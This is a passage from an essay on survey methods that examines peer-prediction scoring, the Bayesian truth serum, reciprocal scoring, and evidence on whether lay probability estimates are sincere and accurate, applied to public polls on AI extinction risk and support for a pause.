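The simplest scheme would pay people whose answers match. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, showed why this encourages lying and proposed a better scheme called the peer-prediction method. Suppose, using their numbers, that half of all restaurants are good and half are poor, and that 85% of diners enjoy their meal at a good one and 45% at a poor one. A woman who has a bad meal now suspects that the restaurant is poor, but the next diner still has a 54% chance of enjoying the meal. If she is paid for matching the next diner's review, she is more likely to earn the money by saying that she enjoyed her meal.

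Miller and colleagues propose that the organiser turn each review into a forecast of the next one and use a proper scoring rule to pay the reviewer for that forecast. The table uses the logarithmic rule.

| What she reports | Forecast that the next diner is pleased | Score if the next diner is pleased | Score if not | Score she expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad meal (the truth) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
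| A good meal | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

She now does better by telling the truth. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

The organiser has to know in advance how common good restaurants are and how often good and bad ones please people. A review site can estimate both from old reviews, but a pollster has no such history for opinions about extinction.

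Another problem is yes-men, a term Miller and colleagues use, following the economist Canice Prendergast. An employee may have her own view of a plan and also some idea of what her boss will think of it. If her reward depends on the boss's report, no scoring formula can recover her own view alone. A respondent who thinks extinction is unlikely but knows that the people around her are alarmed is in much the same position.

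### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a method that doesn't require the organiser to know anything beforehand. He called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers the question and also makes a metaprediction, which is an estimate of how other people will answer. Her answer *k* then earns

information score = ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ),

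where *x*ₖ is the share of people who gave that answer and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so guesses of 4% and 25% have a geometric mean of 10%. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people collectively predicted. Prelec called such answers surprisingly common.

She also earns a score for the accuracy of her own metaprediction,

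prediction score = α × Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ),

where *p*ⱼ is the share she predicted for answer *j*, the sum runs over all the possible answers, and α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less. If α is 1, all the respondents' total scores add up to zero, as Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, point out. A whole group of respondents therefore can't raise its combined score by colluding.

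Scoring answers against other people's answers rewards honesty only if people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, which people usually do. In a 1977 experiment, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign expected more of their fellow students to be willing than students who refused did. Psychologists called this the false consensus effect. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be a sensible inference from a sample of one.

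Suppose everyone begins by thinking that the share of people who consider extinction likely is either 10% or 30%, and that the two are equally probable. A woman who considers extinction likely takes her own opinion as a sign that the share is 30%, and so expects 25% of people to agree with her on average. A woman who considers it unlikely expects only 19% to call it likely. In a large survey where everyone else is honest, they can expect these information scores:

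| Her own view | Share she expects to say "likely" | Her score if she says "likely" | Her score if she says "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is likely | 25% | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| Extinction is unlikely | 19% | −0.20 | +0.01 |

Each respondent does best by telling the truth, even though the woman who considers extinction likely knows she is in a minority. She expects people who disagree with her to underestimate the size of that minority, and so pull the average prediction below the true share.

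The theorem assumes that everyone starts from the same prior belief, updates it correctly in light of their own opinion, and expects others to be honest. It also needs enough respondents that no single answer changes the totals. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. Few people have a belief about public opinion that their own opinion hasn't already influenced, and people who agree with one another still make quite different predictions. Honest answering is also only one of several equilibria.

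Cvitanić and his co-authors proposed a related method called choice-matching in 2019. A respondent picks an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Her reward depends on the accuracy of both her own prediction and the predictions of others who picked the same answer. If people who share an opinion also tend to share expectations about the public, she will expect those who honestly agree with her to predict best, and will want to be grouped with them. Choice-matching also depends on a common prior.

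### Scoring a poll on extinction from AI

Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll collected both kinds of answer used in the truth serum, respondents' own views and their guesses about other people's. It estimated that 9% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. Respondents also guessed what share of the population thought so, and the estimated median guess was 13% and the mean 18%.

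The poll did not pay respondents according to their truth serum scores, so the scores below are only an illustration. Calculating them requires the geometric mean of the guesses, which Rethink Priorities did not publish. But it fitted a beta distribution to the guesses, and a beta distribution with a median of 13% and a mean of 18% has a geometric mean of about 9%.

| Average used for the guesses | Score for "at least moderately likely" | Score for a lower answer |
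|---|---|---|
| Mean, 18% | −0.69 | +0.10 |
| Median, 13% | −0.37 | +0.04 |
| Geometric mean, about 9% | −0.04 | +0.13 |

The formula uses the geometric mean, and on that basis the higher answer scores slightly less than the lower one. Rounding in the published median and mean could remove most of this difference. The difference would reverse if the true share were 11% instead of 9%; the poll's margin of error extended just past 10%.

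Even a clearly negative score wouldn't show that the 9% were exaggerating. Weaver and Prelec compare such a score to a wrong answer on an exam, which doesn't mean the student was trying to get it wrong.

Rethink Priorities instead used the guesses to look for signs that people were misreporting their own beliefs. People who hide an embarrassing opinion may still report honestly that others hold it. Someone might understate her belief in extinction for fear of seeming unhinged, or overstate it for fear of seeming naive. On this reasoning, the guesses of 13% and 18% could mean that people slightly understated their own belief. But Rethink Priorities cautioned that people may overestimate how worried others are, or may have struggled with an unfamiliar kind of question, and it could not tell from its data which explanation was right.

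A third question, about how many people would admit to the belief or behaviour, might help. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* reports that 31% of surveyed PhD candidates admitted to gift authorship, which means naming someone as an author who hasn't earned it. They estimated that 40% of their colleagues had done it, and that only 42% of those would admit it. If the 31% who admitted it were only 42% of those who had done it, the true figure was nearly three in four. A more cautious calculation gave 46%. If Rethink Priorities' respondents had guessed that 60% of people who expect extinction would say so in a poll, the 9% would become 15%. The result depends heavily on respondents' guesses about other people's candour, and someone with a low opinion of the public may guess low for that reason alone.

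### Tests of the truth serum

Weaver and Prelec gave 133 people a list of 72 items, including historical names and terms from the life sciences, and asked which they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise them was exaggerating or being careless. In one group, the third of people with the highest truth-serum scores won $25 each, while in the other, a random third did. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

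People scored with the truth serum claimed to recognise about as many real items as the control group but fewer invented ones, even when each claim earned 10 cents. They also spent nearly a minute longer on a questionnaire that took about seven minutes. However, the researchers had told them that the method rewards honesty, and that an MIT professor had invented it and published it in *Science*, which could explain some of the effect. In another experiment, participants received payments based on their scores without any explanation. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests they were learning from the payments. The serum also did better than asking people to sign an oath to tell the truth.

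*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017) also supports the method. Its tests included coin flips and dice rolls, where the researchers know how an honest group's answers should be distributed, even though they don't know what any one person saw.

Results for opinions are weaker. In *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, Schoenegger (2021) proposed using the serum in studies where participants rate their agreement with philosophical judgments, and found that it changed their answers significantly. This doesn't show that people became more honest, because nobody knows what their honest ratings would have been. Schoenegger and Verheyen also failed to replicate the change in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the study's plan before the data were collected. They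 found no significant difference between people under the serum and people with no incentive.

They treated this as evidence that any effect is no larger than 0.1 on Cramér's *V*, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. With two groups of equal size, a *V* of 0.1 could mean that 45% of one group and 55% of the other give a certain answer. For a rare answer, the shares could be roughly 6% and 12%. So an effect too small to matter for most philosophical questions could still double the share of people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely.

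Researchers are still working out when the serum helps. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, studied whether it reduces socially desirable answers to sensitive questions and whether an interim payment makes a difference. The protocol for *Understanding the key ingredients of the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a study of which parts of the procedure matter.

The serum has worked most clearly when respondents already know the answer, such as whether they have heard of an author or what the coin showed, and only have to decide whether to tell the truth. Someone who has never considered extinction has no such answer to reveal, although a reward might make her think about it more carefully. No published study appears to have tried the serum on the public's estimates of extinction.

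### Shades of belief

Proofs about peer prediction usually assume that each person's opinion matches one of the answers on the form. But beliefs about extinction come in degrees, and a person who thinks the chance is 11% has to decide whether that counts as "moderately likely". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show that having more possible opinions than answers can undermine the incentive to be honest.

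In the simplest example, people earn money for agreeing with one another. Their impressions vary around an average of 0, and the organiser tells them to answer "high" if theirs is above 0.1 and "low" otherwise. Someone at 0.11 should say "high", but she thinks there is only a 48% chance that another person is above the threshold, so she is more likely to be paid if she says "low". Once people like her switch, the effective threshold rises to, say, 0.13. People just above the new threshold then have the same reason to switch, and this continues until everyone says "low" regardless of their impression.

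Frongillo and colleagues also studied a later version of the truth serum designed for small groups. It holds up better, but it often has only one stable dividing line between answers, and where that line falls depends on how people's impressions are distributed, not on the organiser's instructions. A pollster who wanted "moderately likely" to begin at 10% could find that it began at 3% or 30%.

### When everyone shares the feeling

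A more serious objection is that the truth serum rewards people for reporting whatever determines the other respondents' answers, which may be an attitude. Suppose everyone who detests AI says that extinction is likely, everyone else says that it's unlikely, and people know this about one another. If people also think the share who detest AI is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the scores from the earlier example apply unchanged. A woman who detests AI but privately thinks extinction almost impossible can then expect +0.12 if she says "likely" and −0.07 if she says what she believes. Expressing dislike is therefore also an equilibrium, and it earns the same scores as reporting a belief would.

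Prelec's truth serum rewards respondents for honestly answering the question as they understand it, but it can't ensure that they understand it as a question about probability. This isn't a defect in his design, since he meant the serum for tastes and opinions as well as behaviour.

The serum could still deter someone who exaggerates on purpose but expects others to be honest, because exaggerating would lose them money. If a large random sample gave lower extinction estimates under the serum than without it, that would be some evidence of deliberate exaggeration, although more careful thinking could also lower the estimates. If the estimates didn't change, people might be sincere, or they might all be expressing a feeling and expecting others to do the same.

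Choice-matching has the same problem. People who detest AI may well share expectations about the public, so one of them could score best by giving the same answer as the others.

### Reciprocal scoring

One response is to compare people's answers with those of a panel that there is some reason to trust. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with good records into two separate teams and rewarding each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who thinks the other team is trying hard to find the truth does best by trying hard to find it too.

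Other outcomes are possible. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three agree. They could do no work and all say zero, search the internet briefly and all say 100 million, or build serious models and all say 500 million. Each is an equilibrium, because anyone who answered differently from the other two would lose the prize. To rule out the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know someone like her is taking part, and that everyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer.

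Their formal model also includes forecasters who care about the truth for its own sake. Suppose a forecaster gives weight *t* to being right and weight *m* to matching the others, and loses satisfaction in proportion to the square of each error. Her best forecast is then

(*t* × her estimate of the truth + *m* × the answer she expects from the others) ÷ (*t* + *m*).

In the model, everyone's information is unbiased, so a respondent's estimate of the truth is the same as the answer she expects from others. The prize encourages her to gather better information without giving her a reason to misreport what she believes.

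If she thinks the others share a bias, however, the two numbers differ. Suppose a man believes the chance of extinction is 2% but expects everyone else to say 20% because they are frightened. A bigger prize makes his answer less honest. If he gives equal weight to the truth and the prize, he should say 11%, but if the prize matters nine times as much to him, he should say 18.2%.

Karger and colleagues recognise this danger, but argue that people have no reason to expect a biased panel if its members have strong track records. The method therefore depends on how the organiser chooses the panel.

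### Tests of reciprocal scoring

In their first study, in June 2021, 1,284 members of the public (after exclusions) forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and the price of oil. The researchers recruited them through Prolific and randomly assigned them to three groups. In one, the five people with the best Brier scores won $100 each. In another, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, a draw decided who won.

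| Group | Median standardised error, where lower is better |
|---|---|
| Control, prizes by draw | −0.34 |
| Scored against the outcome | −0.53 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters themselves | −0.87 |

People scored against the panel did as well as people scored against the facts, and both groups did better than the control group. On a secondary measure that also accounted for people's stated uncertainty, scoring against the facts was slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51). Both groups also spent longer on the survey than the control group.

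This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make ordinary people forecast more carefully. But it didn't test whether the public can forecast accurately by predicting one another's answers, because the participants were predicting the answers of a panel that was much more accurate than they were. Also, few people have strong feelings about the price of oil. If the target had been the public's own median chance of extinction, a respondent who knew that others were frightened would have had a reason to give an answer that reflected their fear.

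In a second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records predicted how 13 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. The teams could not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. In a survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at 15%.

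The teams agreed with each other, but both forecast too few deaths. In August 2020, their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths by the end of that year and about 110,000 during 2021. There were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Two careful, independent teams can make the same mistake, and a rule that compares them with each other won't reveal it.

### From pandemics to extinction

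Karger and colleagues recommended reciprocal scoring for comparing extinction forecasts with one another. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants gave their own probability for each event and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The organisers could score those predictions without waiting for 2100. Because the questions were separate, a participant who believed 2% and expected others to say 20% could report both figures. But the reward for predicting others' answers gave her no direct reason to be honest about her own.

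If a pollster used reciprocal scoring on the public, the choice of panel would matter greatly. Whatever she believed, a respondent who knew the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 would earn the most by saying 1% if scored against the superforecasters and 6% if scored against the experts. Her answer would show how well she knew the panel's opinion. The superforecasters' record is in short-range predictions, so it doesn't settle which panel to trust about 2100.

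Metapredictions are more informative when researchers also ask for people's own probabilities and pay only for the metapredictions. If people who give 40% expect everyone else to say 5%, they aren't just repeating what they think the public feels. If they expect others to say 40% too, they may be copying the answer they expect from others, or they may be treating their own sincere belief as evidence of what others believe.

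### A vote share mistaken for a probability

A metaprediction is easily confused with a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in 2025, when it reported the first results from LEAP, its panel of AI experts. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, and asked the experts what percentage of LEAP's members would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress. The institute reported these percentages as the average expert's probabilities of rapid and slow progress.

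Suppose one expert is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the rest will choose "moderate". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both expect "rapid" to get 23% of the vote on average. But the first is sure that "rapid" won't be the most popular choice, while the second gives it a 23% chance. The published average can't show which expert is more typical.

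Someone in the second expert's position might give the vote share she thinks most likely, which is 0% rather than 23%, because she sees a 77% chance that nobody will choose "rapid".

Readers raised the problem in November. One of the report's co-authors first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that the panel's later judgment was meant to settle which scenario had come true, but agreed to add that the scenarios were only the best match for reality. By 2 December the institute had gone further and corrected both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP's members will choose the rapid scenario.

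Rethink Priorities' figure of 13% is easy to misread in the same way. It is respondents' median guess of the share of Americans who think extinction from AI within ten years is at least moderately likely. Even if every respondent had guessed correctly, a headline that gave 13% as the chance of extinction would be wrong.

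## How lay probabilities fare when the outcome can be checked

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction. But for three decades economists have asked ordinary people for the percentage chance of events that can be checked, such as losing a job or living to 75, and have then recorded what happened to many of these people. The records show whether the events were more common among people who gave higher numbers, and whether the numbers were about as high as the actual rates.

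### Why economists began asking for percentages

Economists used to distrust what people say about their beliefs and preferred to infer those beliefs from their choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that this can't be done, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Many people offer half. Economists took this as a sign of fairness, but a selfish player who expects a low offer to be refused will also offer half. Manski combined two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations, and four of the six resulting types of player offered an even split.

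Manski's solution was to ask people for probabilities. Phrases such as "fairly likely" mean different things to different people, but a percentage has a fixed meaning, so a researcher can compare it with other people's answers and with how often the event happens. People answered as readily as they answer questions about attitudes, and they used the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5%. Sceptics had told him that people would refuse to answer, or would only say 0, 50 or 100.

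The sceptics had reason to doubt answers of 50%. *What can we learn from the fifties?* examined the Survey of Economic Expectations, which Manski helped to design, and found that at least 65% of the "50%" answers given in 1999–2001 conveyed no information.

Manski accepted that nobody can prove an answer matches what a person privately thinks. He judged answers by whether they were sensible and consistent, and concluded that they mostly are when people are asked about "well-defined events that are relevant to respondents' lives". Extinction from AI would affect every respondent, but few have had any reason to form an expectation about it.

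### Living to 75

In 1992, members of the Health and Retirement Study, a US panel of older people, estimated their chances of living to 75 and to 85. Hurd and McGarry (2002), in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, followed 11,090 of them, aged 46 to 65, for two years. The 183 who died had put their chance of reaching 75 at 45% on average, while those known to have survived had put it at 65%.

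The average answer was also roughly accurate. People born between 1931 and 1941 gave themselves, on average, a 64.5% chance of reaching 75, while official life tables implied 67.7%. They overestimated their chance of reaching 85, giving 43% when the tables implied 35%. Women underestimated their chance of reaching 75 (66% against 75% in the tables), and men slightly overestimated theirs (62% against 59%).

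Changes in people's answers between the two interviews look more like changes of belief than of mood. Women whose mothers had died before 75 lowered their estimate of their own chance of reaching 75 by 12 percentage points. Women whose mothers had died between 75 and 85 lowered their estimate for reaching 85 by about 8 points but hardly changed their estimate for reaching 75. Grief alone would presumably have lowered both. A parent's death also had no clear effect on how people rated their health, so their survival estimates did not simply reflect how they felt.

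Feeling may still have affected these estimates. People whose husband or wife had died lowered their estimated chance of reaching 75 by 9 points, although spouses aren't genetically related, while a brother's or sister's death made no difference. But bereavement may shorten lives, in which case the widowed respondents were right to lower their estimates.

*Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study* (2007) is more critical, finding that answers departed systematically from the life tables and that many people failed to allow for death rates rising with age. The wording of the questions may explain part of this. Even so, answers about survival are the best results in this research, and they are on a subject people know well, since they know how they feel, what their doctor has told them and how long their parents lived.

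### Losing a job

Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, showed that workers' stated chances of losing their jobs help predict who will lose one, even after allowing for the usual demographic risk factors. But the stated chances can be much too high on average. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used 26,640 answers that participants in the Health and Retirement Study gave between 1992 and 2013. On average, they put the chance of losing their job in the next 12 months at 15.7%, about five times the actual rate of 3.1%.

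Yet the answers helped predict job loss. When Hendren compared workers of similar age, pay, occupation and time in the job, each extra 10 points in a worker's answer went with an extra 0.8 points in the real chance of losing the job. Of the workers who said 0%, 1.9% lost their jobs.

The results in Australia were similar. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021) used a panel of more than 17,000 people and found that an extra 10 points in workers' stated chance of losing their job went with an extra 1 to 1.8 points in the real chance. Most workers persistently overestimated the danger, and the overestimate grew as the real risk rose. People may pull every probability towards the middle of the scale, which would raise their estimates of unlikely events, but this can't fully explain the results because it would make the overestimate shrink as the risk rose.

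People at greater risk can give higher probabilities than others even when everyone's answer is far too high. This would happen if, for example, 1,000 workers each gave exactly ten times their real chance of losing their job.

| Stated chance | Workers | Number who lose their job | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| 20% | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| 50% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Average: 17% | 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% |

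A worker who says 50% is five times as likely to lose her job as one who says 10%, so an insurer would learn a lot from these answers. But a newspaper that reported a 17% risk would overstate the actual risk of 1.7% by a factor of ten. On the Brier score, the workers' average penalty would be about three times that of someone who said 1.7% for every worker without knowing anything about them individually.

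The correlation between the workers' answers and what happened to them is only 0.09, although their ranking is perfect. Most people who face a 5% risk escape it, so even excellent forecasts of rare events correlate weakly with the outcomes. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that people's numbers are worthless. Their numbers can also be too high or too low and still have a clearly positive correlation with the outcomes.

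In the example, a researcher can work out from the 17 lost jobs that every answer should be divided by ten, but nobody can work out such a correction for extinction.

### A high average without a protest

Hendren suggests that the job-loss answers may have been so high because people were too pessimistic, or because errors in using the scale pushed up the average, as they tend to do near zero. He therefore treats the stated number as a noisy and possibly biased measure of the belief that governs what a person would pay for insurance.

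The median estimate of job loss was much closer to the actual rate than the mean was. In the 3,561 responses that Manski reports from a different US survey in the 1990s, the mean reported chance of losing a job was 14.7%, but the median was 5%. A quarter of workers said 0%, and a quarter said 20% or more. The actual rate in the two US panels that Hendren used was about 3% a year. A long tail of high answers can therefore pull the mean far above the median even on a question as ordinary as whether people will lose their own jobs. The same pattern in Rethink Priorities' extinction poll (median 15%, mean 26%) isn't by itself evidence that the people in the tail were venting.

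Some workers may have used the job question to complain about their employer, but their families seem to have taken the danger seriously. The spouses of respondents who put the chance of losing their job above 50% were about 2 percentage points more likely to have recently started paid work than the spouses of those who said 0%. This is a large difference, since only 3.9% of all spouses had recently started paid work. The difference was much the same in families where the worker went on to keep the job.

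### Teenagers' chances of dying

A person's own death within a year is probably the closest thing to extinction that researchers have asked about and can check, because it is frightening, very unlikely for a young person, and outside the respondent's experience. Baruch Fischhoff, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and their colleagues studied the answers of about 3,500 Americans aged 15 and 16 to a 1997 national survey, which asked for the chances of events such as finishing school, having a baby, going to prison and dying.

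Most of the teenagers' answers were reasonable or a little too hopeful, and a later follow-up by Bruine de Bruin and two colleagues found that the answers helped to predict what happened to them. The main exception was their answers about death. On average, they gave themselves nearly a one in five chance of dying in the next year, about 200 times the true figure for their age group, which was below one in a thousand.

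Some of those who said 50% probably meant that nobody can know. But the answers weren't entirely random, because teenagers who said they lived with direct threats, such as an unsafe neighbourhood, gave higher chances of dying. Evidently someone can give sensible percentages for questions about school and vastly overstate the chance of a remote catastrophe in the same questionnaire, while still giving a higher number if the danger is greater.

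If the median of 15% for extinction from AI were too high by the same factor as the workers' average, the corrected figure would be 3%. If it were too high by the teenagers' factor, the corrected figure would be less than 0.1%. Neither is a usable estimate, because there is no way to tell which factor applies to extinction, or whether the 15% is too high at all.

### From expectations to money

Another check is whether people's choices follow from their stated expectations. In 2015 Olivier Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and three co-authors published an experiment in which people forecast inflation and then chose repeatedly between two investments, with real money at stake. One investment paid a fixed sum, and the other's payout depended on inflation over the coming year. People's forecasts correlated with their choices, and most participants chose roughly as economic theory says someone with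 their forecast should. Those who didn't tended to have less education and to be less comfortable with numbers. Since the forecasts came from an ordinary survey question, this is good evidence that most people meant them.

Outside the laboratory, the link is much weaker. Stefano Giglio and three co-authors (2021) surveyed clients of the investment company Vanguard and matched their answers to their accounts. Investors who expected the stock market to return one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.7 points more of their portfolio in shares. A textbook formula implies a far stronger response. The share of wealth to hold in stocks is

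(expected return − safe return) ÷ (*γ* × *σ*²),

where *γ* measures how much the investor dislikes risk and *σ* is the volatility of the market. If *γ* is 4 and *σ* is 20%, one extra point of expected return should add 0.01 ÷ 0.16, or about 6 points. The real response was roughly a ninth of that.

The response was stronger among investors who were confident in their beliefs, paid attention to their accounts and traded often. A change of belief didn't predict when investors would trade, but it helped predict whether they bought or sold when they did. Inertia and inattention therefore explain at least part of the weak link, and neither implies that the investors were insincere. Investors who gave a higher chance of a stock-market disaster in the survey also expected lower returns, and when an investor's estimate of that chance rose, the return they expected tended to fall. Their answers about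 a rare event were therefore consistent with their other expectations.

Research on job loss is also mixed. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019), in *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances*, linked survey answers to administrative records and found that workers who thought they might lose their jobs bought cheaper cars and were less likely to buy new ones. But Australian households cut their spending by about 9% when someone became unemployed, and *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* found that the cut was about as large when the worker had expected it. Stephens also found little sign that expecting a job loss reduced the fall in a household's consumption.

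If people's beliefs about their own savings and wages affect their behaviour this weakly, a weak link between their extinction estimates and their behaviour would be poor evidence that the estimates are insincere.

### Forecasts about AI

Public forecasts about AI itself can be checked sooner than forecasts of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the panel predicted the end-of-year result on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR. The benchmark measures the longest software tasks, by the time a human expert would need, that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

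The public's median forecast was 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, so the typical public forecast was already too low with more than seven months to go. AI experts and superforecasters did only slightly better, with medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours. The groups differed much more about when AI would manage 8-hour tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

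The public was also the least enthusiastic group, with 42% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 57.5% of experts. Someone who wanted to sound an alarm about AI could have forecast very rapid progress, and the typical member of the public did the opposite. But a low forecast can also express an attitude, such as contempt for a technology the person considers overhyped. Comparing the accuracy of people who like AI with that of people who dislike it would help show whether feelings about AI distort these forecasts, and in which direction.

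The public's typical forecast for the economy looks moderate. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 2.5% in all five groups, somewhat above the 2% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect. That forecast can be checked in a few years. The groups' agreement doesn't make it right, as the METR forecasts show.

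A broader test, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), covers many subjects besides AI. It gave members of the public and superforecasters the same 200 questions, drawn from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices and counts of protests. Its Brier scores run from 0 (perfect) to 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the first round, in 2024, the public's median forecasts scored about 0.12 and the superforecasters' about 0.10. The leading AI models of the time did about as well as the public, and several newer models had overtaken the public by late 2025.

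A score of 0.12 is far better than guessing, but two features of the test make the public look more accurate than it is. The score is for the median of several people's answers, which removes many individual mistakes. And until a market question is settled, the organisers score answers against the market's current forecast, so part of the result measures agreement with other forecasters.

The test also barely measures accuracy on tiny probabilities. When an event has almost no chance of happening, someone who says 5% scores only 0.0025 worse than someone who says one in a million, about a tenth of the gap between the public and the superforecasters. The public could therefore do well on ForecastBench and still be as unsure as the graduates in the tournament survey were about whether the risk of extinction is 5% or 1 in 15 million.

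Skill at short-range questions may not help people forecast extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-range questions from its 2022 tournament and found no clear relation between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

### What carries over to extinction

The survival and job questions succeed largely because respondents have private knowledge. A worker knows when her manager has stopped inviting her to meetings, and a man knows when he gets breathless on the stairs. Hendren found that workers know things about their job prospects that can't be inferred from their age, pay or occupation. Almost nobody has private knowledge of whether humanity will survive. A few people inside AI companies may know something relevant, but a national poll will rarely reach them.

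Job loss also differs from human extinction in that some people face a higher risk than others. A researcher can therefore check whether workers who say 40% lose their jobs more often than those who say 2%. Everyone faces the same risk of human extinction, so if one person says 2% and another says 40%, the gap can't reflect a difference in the danger each of them is in. The job studies mainly establish that workers' answers can rank them by risk, and there is no such ranking for extinction.

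People also get feedback about their risk of losing a job. A worker who puts her risk at 30% a year and still has the same job ten years later has good reason to lower her estimate, because at that risk she would have had only a 3% chance of keeping it that long. She also sees which of her colleagues are laid off. Yet most of the Australian workers overestimated their risk year after year. About one American worker in 30 loses a job each year. If experience doesn't correct people's estimates of a risk that common, there is little reason to trust the size of their probabilities for human extinction, which has never happened.

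These differences are good reasons not to treat 15% as a measurement of the risk, but weaker reasons to conclude that people who give that answer don't mean it. People use the same scale to report real expectations about their health, work and savings. They adjust their answers for sensible reasons and sometimes act on them. They are unlikely to all stop reporting expectations when a pollster asks about extinction. The teenagers' answers suggest that people more likely make a sincere estimate of a remote and frightening event and give a number that is far too high.

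Pollsters could use questions whose answers can be checked to learn how each respondent uses the probability scale. Suppose two women both put the chance of extinction from AI at 20%. The first also gives a 20% chance that she will lose her job this year and a 20% chance that her house will burn down. The second gives 3% for her job and 0.3% for the fire. The first woman may say 20% about anything that sounds bad and unlikely. The second can tell small risks apart but still chose a high number for AI, so her 20% is either a considered estimate or a strong feeling about AI in particular. Pollsters should ask her a follow-up question to find out which.

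## Whether people's own estimates predict support for regulation or a pause

In most surveys, people who see more danger in AI support tougher policies, but we would expect this whether their estimates express beliefs or attitudes. Someone who believes that AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity has a strong reason to want governments to slow it down, and someone who says 20% because she strongly dislikes AI probably wants that too.

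### Totals from separate questions

In the Politico poll of September 2026, 48% of Americans said AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits, according to The Express Tribune. Landymore reports that Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%.

Neither report breaks these answers down by how much risk people saw, and the totals allow almost any link between perceived risk and support for a pause. 63% saw at least a moderate risk. If everyone who wanted a pause was in that group, 76% of the group wanted one. If as many supporters of a pause as possible came from the other 37%, the share falls to 17%. We can be sure only that at least 15% of adults saw at least a moderate risk and didn't choose a pause. The pause option also combined two reasons, so someone who thinks AI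 is harmless but has no use for better AI could have picked it.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll later that month, 73% were concerned about human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Even if every concerned person supported the standards, nearly half of everyone else must have too, so people evidently have other reasons to regulate AI.

Pollsters can ask people directly why they want regulation or a pause. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Respondents rated "replacement" and "extinction" highest among the reasons for not developing it. But someone who wants a pause because they hate AI companies may still give extinction a high rating, since it is the gravest reason on the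 list.

### Surveys that ask the same people about both

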